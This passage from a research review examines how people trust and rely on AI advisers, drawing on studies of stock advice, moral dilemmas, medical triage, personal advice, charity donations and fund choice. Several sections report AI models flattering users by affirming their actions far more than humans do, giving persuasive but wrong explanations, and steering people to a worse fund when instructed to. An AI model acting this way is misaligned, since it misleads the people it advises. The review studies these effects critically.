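| Content to rely on it (1 to 7) | 5.15 | 5.04 | .600 |
| Belief that it knew the stocks well (1 to 7) | 6.08 | 5.96 | .538 |
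| Correlation with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | not reported |

In this study, people were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, but their answers to the two questions about trust did not differ significantly. Only those whose preferences both advisers had recorded reasonably well were significantly more content to rely on the extroverted one (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034). *The Decision to Verify*, by Yazan and colleagues, therefore overstates the evidence when it cites the study as showing that people trust an extroverted adviser more despite objectively worse guidance.

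The difference in decision quality could also be due to chance. If people ranked the four companies at random, the correlations between their rankings and a fixed ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.58. With 31 people per adviser, the difference between the two advisers' average correlations would have a standard error of roughly 0.15, about the size of the difference Takayanagi and colleagues found. We can conclude that people preferred an adviser that showed no sign of being better, but not that this adviser was worse.

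If the extroverted adviser did give worse guidance, its tone was probably not the only reason. It used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones, but the researchers found that it also overlooked serious drawbacks of the companies. Its persona therefore affected which facts people heard as well as how friendly it sounded. In the quiz experiment, Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by having the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers.

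In the other part of the study, 29 people compared an adviser that used their stated preferences with one that ignored them. The average correlation with the expert's ranking was 0.31 with the personalized adviser and 0.11 with the other. It was 0.48 when the personalized adviser had recorded more than half the preferences correctly, and −0.23 otherwise. Yet participants gave both advisers the same average rating for knowledge of the stocks (5.69 out of 7).

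Tailoring the substance of advice may therefore affect decisions a lot without changing trust ratings. But the negative correlation doesn't prove that bad tailoring misled people. Some participants confused basic concepts, such as growth and value stocks, and so gave the adviser wrong information. They might have ranked the companies badly with any adviser. Both parts of the study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and current models would probably record people's preferences more accurately.

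### Agreement as a reason for trust

Sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or wants, can earn trust because people reasonably take agreement as a sign that both they and the adviser are right. But if the adviser would have agreed no matter what the user said, its agreement isn't evidence that either of them is right.

In the worked example, the person and the AI agree on 54 decisions in 100, and the person is right on 42 of those, or 78%, compared with 60% overall. Agreement should therefore make the person considerably more confident. If the AI instead agrees with the person in half of the cases where it would otherwise disagree, they agree on 77 decisions and the person is right on 51, or 66%. If it always agrees, the person is right on 60% of those decisions, the same as overall. An AI that always agrees can't change anyone's answer, but people may trust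 it more than an honest one.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one example reported by The Decoder, someone who had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins asked whether that was okay. The most popular human answer was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

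The paper published in *Science* covers three experiments with 2,405 people. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe two experiments, with 1,604 people, in detail. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict that someone had described on Reddit, then read an AI response that either affirmed the poster's actions or explained why the poster was in the wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

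The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the affirming AI than with the critical one.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's performance | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust in the AI | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

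Affirmation changed people's opinion of their own conduct more than their trust in the AI. People didn't seem to recognize it as flattery, and they described the affirming AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one.

In these two experiments, Cheng and colleagues measured willingness to make amends by asking whether participants agreed that they should apologize, do something to improve the situation or change their behaviour. They did not check whether anyone later apologized or went back to the AI. Their evidence for dependence was higher trust and participants' answers about whether they would use the AI for similar questions in future. Answers given after one session are weak evidence of what people would do over months.

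The first experiment also varied tone, with half the responses sounding like a close friend and half like a machine. Tone didn't affect whether people thought they were in the right, but it did affect how much agreement raised their moral trust in the AI. The published coefficients imply an increase of about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the AI sounded like a machine, and almost none when it sounded like a friend. A chatbot may therefore be able to criticize someone kindly without losing their trust, but this result comes from one of several statistical interactions the researchers tested and needs confirming.

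Companies also train language models partly on users' immediate ratings. If people give higher ratings to responses that agree with them, this training will make models more sycophantic even if no one intends it. It would also favour any other style people like, whether or not the advice is better.

### When a chatbot is right to agree

An adviser that affirms someone's actions may be correct, since many people who ask for advice have done nothing wrong. In the preprint's collection of general advice questions, human advisers affirmed the user's actions in 39% of the responses that took a clear position. These advisers were professional columnists and Reddit users, who had no friendship with the user to protect. Friends and relatives often hear only one side of a quarrel, and they may well agree with the user more than strangers do. A chatbot could therefore be more sycophantic than a stranger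 on Reddit but no more so than the friend someone would otherwise have asked.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the writer to be at fault. The models disagreed with the readers' verdict in 51% of cases, but a model that answered at random would have disagreed in about 50%. Without a matching set of posts in which readers had sided with the writer, the result doesn't show whether the models favoured the user or judged poorly. The comparison with human answers to general questions is better evidence of bias.

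In the experiment about people's own conflicts, the critical AI had instructions to find the person at fault whatever they described. No group talked to a balanced adviser or went without one, so the affirming AI may have made people more self-righteous, or the critical one may have made them feel guilty about things that weren't their fault. Some participants would have been right to trust the critical AI less.

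The imagined conflicts avoid part of this problem because Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. But the researchers deliberately chose posts on which GPT-4o disagreed with those readers, and such cases may be more debatable than most.

A more direct test would have both people in a quarrel describe it separately to the same chatbot. If the chatbot regularly told each person that they had behaved well and the other had not, its agreement would not be evidence of who was right.

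## Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Unlike a warm tone, the reasons given for an answer can bear on whether it is right. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether 8,051 is prime, and it answers yes. It adds that the number is odd, doesn't end in 5, and isn't divisible by 3 (because its digits add up to 14), 7, 11 or 13. All of this is true and makes the answer sound careful, but the answer is wrong because 8,051 is 83 × 97.

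This explanation makes the answer plausible but doesn't give the reader an easy way to check it. The reader would have to keep trying larger primes. If the chatbot had answered that 8,051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, the reader could have checked that with one multiplication.

An explanation that only persuades makes people follow both right and wrong advice more often, so relative AI reliance (RAIR) rises and relative self-reliance (RSR) falls. An explanation that helps people check the advice, a quality researchers call verifiability, can raise both.

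### Feeling that one understands

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. People then wrote out, step by step, how a device worked, and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, and the size of the drop is the usual measure of the illusion. The drop was much smaller for other kinds of knowledge, such as film plots, so general overconfidence can't fully explain the illusion.

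This is the illusion that He and colleagues offered as a cause of the overreliance in their loan experiment. They could have tested for it by asking participants to write out how the AI had reached a verdict and then rate their understanding again. If the illusion caused the overreliance, ratings should have dropped most among the participants who accepted the most wrong advice. Without that test, we can't rule out that participants knew they didn't understand the AI and followed it anyway.

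*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides some indirect evidence for the illusion. Participants saw answers from DeepSeek R1, a "reasoning" model that generates a long working text before its answer. Some also saw that working text, while others saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards. People said the justification helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the working text. The second model had no record of how the first had reached its answer, so people evidently felt they were learning about a process from a text that couldn't describe it.

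### When checking is worth the effort

Someone who gets advice from an AI can accept it, do the task alone, or use the explanation to check the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of each option against the benefit of being right. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking considerably easier.

They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. A second experiment added 170 people who got the route as a written list of directions ("left, left, up").

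The table gives the estimated reduction in overreliance with the highlighted route, in the units of the researchers' statistical model. Zero means no difference.

| Maze | Compared with | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | no explanation | 0.2 (−1.7 to 2.2) |
| Medium (25 × 25) | no explanation | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.1) |
| Hard (50 × 50) | no explanation | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.8) |
| Medium (25 × 25) | written directions | 1.6 (0.6 to 2.8) |
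| Hard (50 × 50) | written directions | 1.6 (0.7 to 2.6) |

The highlighted route clearly helped on hard mazes, where it also raised accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help on medium mazes too, but the evidence was too weak to confirm it. Written directions, which people had to trace through the maze themselves, made no difference compared with no explanation. So having an explanation on the screen didn't by itself make people trust the AI's wrong answers more.

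In a third, exploratory experiment, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and each got about three wrong answers from the AI, so the true rate could still be several per cent. The test is also artificial, because if an AI could mark its own mistakes, people wouldn't need to find them.

In the fourth experiment, where higher pay reduced overreliance, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. The AI was wrong one time in four, so checking every answer perfectly would earn an extra 0.25 cents per maze at the lower rate and 12.5 cents at the higher one. The same arithmetic suggests that people will check less as AI improves. If the AI were wrong only one time in fifty, perfect checking would earn just 1 extra cent per maze at the higher rate. People who stop checking a very accurate chatbot may therefore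 be making a reasonable choice, even though they will miss more of the remaining errors.

A final experiment with 76 people estimated how much money the explanations were worth to them. They valued an explanation more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to follow.

The maze task was unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer had a visible flaw. Most explanations of AI decisions are more like those in the loan experiment, which could be accurate even when the decision was wrong. *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that this is why explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either would alone.

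*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly look up facts elsewhere, generate a second response or ask for the reasoning. But asking for the reasoning helps only if the reply might expose the mistake. In the prime number example, more of the same reasoning could make the wrong answer more convincing.

### Advice with the reasons removed

If explanations persuade people, removing them should make advice less influential. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. In May 2023, they asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice that ChatGPT had generated in December 2022, either with its argument or as a recommendation alone. The researchers attributed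 the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral adviser.

The table shows how many of the 1,269 people judged it right to push the stranger.

| Stated source | Argument included | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | no | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser | yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | no | 78% | 19% |

Advice had a large effect, but adding an argument did not increase it. With ChatGPT as the stated source, the gap between the two kinds of advice was 43 points with an argument and 54 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. People found advice more plausible when it came with an argument (for ChatGPT, 3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6). Measuring only plausibility would therefore have wrongly suggested that the argument made the advice more influential.

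Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice as a way out of a painful choice, then find reasons for having followed it. They didn't test this motive directly, and in the abstract of the published version, *Justification optional*, they say only that advice "might" offer such an escape.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used less dramatic dilemmas and a chatbot that participants had already talked to. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds it would sell for $300 online. Participants gave their view on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic before and after the chatbot recommended the selfish option.

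Each of the 663 participants saw one of three versions of the advice. One gave sensible reasons, and another restated the dilemma in place of reasons. The third gave absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if they sold for only $200.

Without reasons, the advice moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. With sensible reasons, the published averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points, but this was not significantly different from the shift without reasons. Absurd reasons moved people 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as they see nothing obviously wrong with it.

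Trust ratings again predicted influence poorly. In another experiment in the same paper, people rated a chatbot much less trustworthy if it had previously given them inappropriate, rambling advice. Yet its next recommendation changed their views as much as one from a chatbot with a good record.

These results are good evidence that people can follow moral advice without an argument for it. They are weaker evidence that arguments don't matter in general, because the main reasons on each side of these dilemmas are obvious from the question. For example, people can already see that $300 is more than $200. But an argument about an unfamiliar factual question can give people new information. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, far more people gave up a right answer after a conversation than after a hint without reasons.

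Also, the absurd reasons show only that people notice obvious faults. A chatbot's mistakes are usually more like the one about 8,051, where nothing in the explanation looks wrong.

### Explanations of wrong answers

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites two 2024 fact-checking studies in which AI-written explanations persuaded people of false conclusions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

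In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three of the four groups also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

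Explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = .44). People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but more persuasive language didn't increase reliance further. The extremely persuasive version mainly slowed people down. In an exploratory analysis, much of the additional reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong, even though participants learned the correct answer after every decision and so had a good chance to notice misleading explanations.

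Palod and colleagues asked 125 people to judge whether DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had finished secondary school, so most could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
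|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's working text | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the working text | 66% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, working texts and one-sided arguments each raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and acceptance of wrong answers by four points at most. These results are more encouraging than the abstract, which says that both increase acceptance regardless of whether the answer is correct. On average, only arguments for and against made people clearly more cautious about wrong answers. But each average comes from only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a seven-point difference between two groups could easily be due to chance.

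*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an explanation can stop people from noticing mistakes. In the study, 162 people checked facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the AI's answers were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation but not the article.

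The rows on right and wrong answers are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |

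The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = .08), but people with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. They made up for most of this by accepting nearly every right answer. If these rates held, people with the explanation would be the most accurate group whenever the AI was right more than about 82% of the time. But the purpose of the task was to catch errors, and the explanation was by far the worst aid for that.

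It is less clear that the explanation's content persuaded people. Irons and colleagues told this group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed that AI to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected to wrong ones. Participants could reasonably treat its approval as an independent second opinion, so some may have accepted an answer because another AI seemed to agree with it, regardless of the reasons it gave.

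Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) got a different result when they let people see the explanation and the evidence together. Their 208 participants saw eight claims with an AI's verdict on each, and could click to open two source documents. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

People used the AI's wrong verdicts 39% of the time with an explanation of the verdict, 32% with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and 36% with neither. These differences were not significant. But explanations seemed to replace some checking, as 55–57% of people who had them opened every document, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

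The explanations quoted or summarized the documents, so people could compare them with the originals, and some participants reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by doing so. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the explanation had nothing to compare it with. This difference fits the cost-benefit account, although the experiments also differed in their tasks and the choices they offered. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an AI could still mislead people by quoting real evidence selectively or out of context.

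Seeing evidence can also change how much people trust a model without changing how much they rely on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that matched a language model's claims about research papers to evidence. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface (p = .015), but their reliance on it did not change detectably (p = .313).

### Whether better models give explanations that are easier to check

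All of these experiments used models that are now old. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, but the flaws in its explanations for wrong answers may be harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. A judge first decides whether each answer is correct without seeing an explanation. This sorts the answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether the judge's verdict was right. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how often a judge who also sees the explanation reaches the correct verdict. Random guessing would score 0.5.

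Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to have lower scores. The difference came mainly from wrong answers. Training on preferred responses also made one small model's errors harder to catch. When judges missed one of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems without an explanation, they caught it with an explanation 72% of the time before the training and 60% after.

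The judges were AI models, so this is only indirect evidence about people. In a small comparison with 19 students, explanations of mathematics answers didn't help: 81% of verdicts were correct with an explanation and 84% without. A better model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be on harder questions, where errors would be difficult to spot in any explanation, and the scoring method only partly corrects for this. Even the strongest models tested, such as Grok 4, are more than a year old.

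Zhu and colleagues made errors easier to catch only by adding information. For mathematics, they had a model compare its solution with other attempts at the same problem and include any inconsistencies in the explanation. Rewriting the explanation in a different style didn't help.

### Telling persuasion from deference

When people accept a wrong answer that comes with an explanation, the explanation may have convinced them, or they might have accepted the answer without it. To tell which, an experiment needs a comparison group that sees text of similar length but with no real reasons in it. Landes and colleagues used a restatement of the dilemma as this text, but their questions had no known correct answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether explanations lead people to accept wrong ones.

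*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) used such a control with 14 AI judges. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect", adding a plausible explanation led them to accept it 36–39% of the time. With an empty explanation in the same format, they accepted it only 10% of the time. The content of the explanation therefore mattered to these AI judges, not just its presence. An equivalent experiment with people could compare real reasons with filler for both right and wrong answers.

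| If people mainly… | Effect of reasons on accepting right answers | Effect of reasons on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| defer to the answer | none | none |
| find the reasons persuasive | increase | increase |
| use the reasons to check | increase | decrease |

The moral dilemmas fit the first row. Marusich and colleagues' results look more like the second, but the study had no filler group, so people may simply have responded to having more text. The hard mazes fit the third row for wrong answers, since people could see that the AI's route went through a wall. One row need not describe every kind of advice. People probably defer more when they already know the arguments, and they can probably check advice only when the explanation gives them something they can test.

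A good experiment would therefore use factual questions where people don't already know the reasons behind the answers, and record their first answers. It should also use mistakes a current model actually made, with the explanations it gave, because planted errors may be easier or harder to notice than the ones people encounter in practice.

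## Trials on health, money and personal choices

Right answers are easy to count in quizzes and mazes, but people often ask chatbots about more serious matters, such as whether to see a doctor about a pain or where to put their savings. Trials on these subjects come closer to real decisions, although most still use invented cases or small sums of money. They also rarely measure trust, reliance and decision quality together.

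### Deciding whether to see a doctor

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do. One described a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five options, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right option for each of the ten cases, and four others had listed the conditions a doctor might suspect.

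The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
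|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right option, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Chose the right option, user with model | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

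None of the models significantly changed how often people chose the right option. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model, which implies that up to about 48% of the control group named one.

The models performed about 26 percentage points worse when advising users than they were capable of. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, though seven of those users supplied more later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. The models also made mistakes, and in one conversation a model gave both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number. In another case, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain.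 GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which may explain the different advice.

Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the user's answer. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were relevant. Users then listed 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they picked out the good suggestions only slightly better than chance. The scoring somewhat exaggerates this second loss because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favoured the models' longer lists.

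Many of these participants had a right answer on the screen but left it out, which is a different problem from overreliance. Trusting the chatbot more would not have solved it. Someone who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have included a relevant one about 69% of the time, but two-thirds of the list would have been wrong.

The trial measured trust, outcomes and reliance, though it assessed reliance mostly by asking people how much each source had influenced them. People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they did no better. This fits the pattern of higher trust without greater accuracy, but users of the other two models, Llama 3 and Command R+, showed no such difference. People's confidence in their decisions was about the same with GPT-4o and Llama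 3 as in the control group, and lower with Command R+.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right option 57% of the time, much better than people did with the same chatbots. At least for naming conditions, the simulated patients also struggled with different cases than people did. A company that tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how much it helps and look for problems in the wrong cases.

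Nobody in the trial was ill, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. They also had the symptoms in writing and could have pasted them into the chat. A real patient has to notice and describe the symptoms, but has more reason to make the effort.

The trial took place in autumn 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best ones. A current model would presumably choose the right option more often when given the full description, but it would still miss a symptom the user left out unless it asked. Search engines, which rarely showed AI-written answers at the time, now often do, so repeating the trial today would partly compare one AI system with another.

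A similar problem affects questions about money. According to MIT Sloan (2026), researchers simulated the results of AI financial advice and found that questions written by people with more financial knowledge, or more experience with AI, led to greater wealth. Nobody acted on the advice, but the finding suggests that the people who most need help may get worse answers because of how they ask.

### Doctors with a language model

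Doctors know which symptoms to mention, so they should leave out less information when they consult a model. Even so, Bean and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which doctors gained little or nothing from using one. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a study by Brodeur and colleagues, doctors with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI help did no better than without it, and worse than the AI.

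Bean and colleagues attribute such results to doctors' difficulty in judging an AI's recommendations and combining them with their own view. When this makes doctors rely too little on a more accurate model, more trust could help. The small gain for clinicians in the review by Wang and colleagues suggests that AI helps them more than these three experiments imply. All three experiments also predate current models, which probably outperform unaided doctors by a wider margin.

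### Following advice about one's own life

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied whether people act on a chatbot's advice after the conversation ends, which invented cases can't show. They asked 2,302 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about something from their own lives. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to say whether they had followed the advice and to answer questions about their mood and well-being.

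One of the nine groups was a control group, whose members talked to the chatbot about hobbies and interests instead. The other eight groups received different versions of the adviser. Some versions had safety instructions based on psychological therapies, some were told to give concrete steps, and some had access to the person's details and earlier answers.

Of the people who discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Giving the chatbot access to personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, and neither of the other two variations had a reliable effect. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the chatbot advised.

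These figures depend on what people remember and are willing to report. "Following" advice to exercise more could mean starting a new routine or taking one walk, which the person might have taken without the advice. Some participants may also have wanted to seem cooperative when the study asked them back for a second session.

The control group's chatbot had no instructions to give advice and gave much less of it, yet 59.5% of this group also said they had followed its advice. Some probably did try a recipe or a running route it suggested. But because the control group's rate was so high, the 75.6% in the other group can't all be due to persuasive advice about serious problems. The 16-point difference between the groups better indicates what was special about those conversations.

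People who received personal advice at first reported lower well-being than people who talked about hobbies, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less pleasant. At the follow-up, the two groups did not differ. People whose adviser knew their personal details reported higher well-being than those whose adviser did not, so the kind of advice may still have mattered.

Using a conversation about hobbies as the control separates the effect of the advice from the effect of having someone, or something, to talk to. The result is discouraging, since the advice seems to have added nothing lasting. This comparison can't show whether the conversations themselves helped. If a friendly chat does people good whatever the subject, both groups could have gained equally, and detecting that would require a group that had no conversation.

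The trial could have missed a modest benefit, however. The published counts imply a control group of roughly 230 people, so a simple comparison of average well-being has a margin of error of about ±0.14 standard deviations (less if the researchers adjust for earlier scores). If following the advice raised a person's well-being by 0.15 standard deviations, the advised group's average would rise by only about 0.11, because a quarter of people did not follow it. An effect that small would be hard to distinguish from zero. Two or three weeks is also a short time to judge a career decision.

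Luettgau and colleagues measured reliance by self-report, and they also measured well-being, an outcome that people care about. They asked people to rate the conversation and say whether they intended to follow the advice, which is related to trust but not the same thing. Well-being is only a rough guide to the quality of the advice, since a person may be right to leave a job and still feel worse for a month.

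### Sharing a lottery prize with a charity

People's actions are more reliable evidence of influence than their memories. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully what kind of adviser they had. After exclusions, the data came from 572 people, including the human advisers.

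People rated the language model as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations (d = 0.92). They also found it more rational and convincing. The model wrote about eight times as many words as the advisers and gave reasons for its recommendations far more often.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
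| Another participant | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

None of the differences between the groups was significant, so the more trusted adviser had no detectable influence on how much people gave. The paper's title goes a little further, saying that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. The evidence for that is weaker for the language model. The published test implies that its effect, compared with no advice, could be anywhere from a fall of about £10, a third of the average donation, to a rise of £1.

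One reason so much trust had so little effect is that the advisers recommended similar things. When they suggested a sum, the language model's average was £36.70 and the human advisers' was £35.90. Maier and colleagues also gave the language model the donation decision directly, without a conversation, and it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it evidently adapted to what the person wanted.

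The language model also affirmed the person's intentions in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, according to an AI system that classified the conversations. Earlier comparisons by Cheng and colleagues took their human answers largely from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Here the human advisers were ordinary participants with nearly the same instructions as the model, so this is better evidence that chatbots affirm people more than other people do. People who saw their adviser as more agreeable also tended to see it as less manipulative, whether the adviser was a person or a machine.

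So much agreement probably gave people little reason to change their plans. Participants with an adviser had stated a preference before the conversation. That preference accounts for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave, by a rough calculation from the published test.

The experiment measured trust and behaviour but not decision quality, because there is no correct amount to give to charity. It therefore shows only that people can trust an adviser without visibly following it.

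The human advisers in the donation experiment were also amateurs, and people may trust professionals more. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), participants rated expert advice above AI advice on nine of ten measures, including how well it suited the person asking. They thought AI advice was more likely to mislead someone with little financial knowledge. Advice in the style of an online community is closer to what the amateur advisers could offer, and participants did not rate it above AI advice on overall quality, trust or reliance.

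### A choice between two funds

Luck makes most investment decisions hard to judge. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem with two imaginary funds that tracked the same index and differed only in their fees. Participants first decided how much to put into a fund in each of six periods, between 15 and 100 units of play money that the researchers later exchanged for pounds. They then chose a fund:

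- Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value.
- Fund B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

The index multiplies both investments equally, so only the fees matter:

share of each payment that counts = (payment − fixed fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

For a payment of 50, this gives 43.7 with Fund A and 42.7 with Fund B. For a payment of 100, it gives 89.2 and 91.2. Fund A is therefore better for payments up to 66 and Fund B for payments of 67 or more, whatever happens to the index. Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund.

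The advice came from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, from another participant or from someone who worked as a financial adviser. Each adviser had to promote either the better fund or the worse one, chosen at random. Human advisers earned a commission if they succeeded. The table shows how many people chose the better fund, and its last column averages the two before it.

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Average |
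|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated owner | 87% | 34% | 61% |
| Chatbot from the person's bank | 90% | 35% | 63% |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% | 64% |
| Financial adviser | 82% | 38% | 60% |

The chatbot was more persuasive than the other participants, whichever fund it promoted. It improved decisions by more than 20 points when it promoted the better fund and worsened them by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. If it promoted each fund equally often, people would do slightly worse with it than on their own. It would have to promote the better fund in more than about 55% of cases to improve decisions overall.

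An honest chatbot would easily pass that threshold. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini to identify the better fund instead of promoting one, it was right 99% of the time. If people followed such a chatbot as readily as they followed the one in the experiment, about 87% of them would choose the better fund. That would be a large improvement, and one of the clearest cases in this literature of conversational advice helping people decide. The danger is that whoever writes the chatbot's instructions can tell it to promote a fund instead.

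Telling people about a conflict of interest did not protect them. Those with the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, might earn a bonus depending on their choice, but they were as easy to mislead as people without this information. However, they did not learn which fund would earn the bonus, so they knew that the advice might be biased but not in which direction. A notice that the bank earns more from Fund A might work better.

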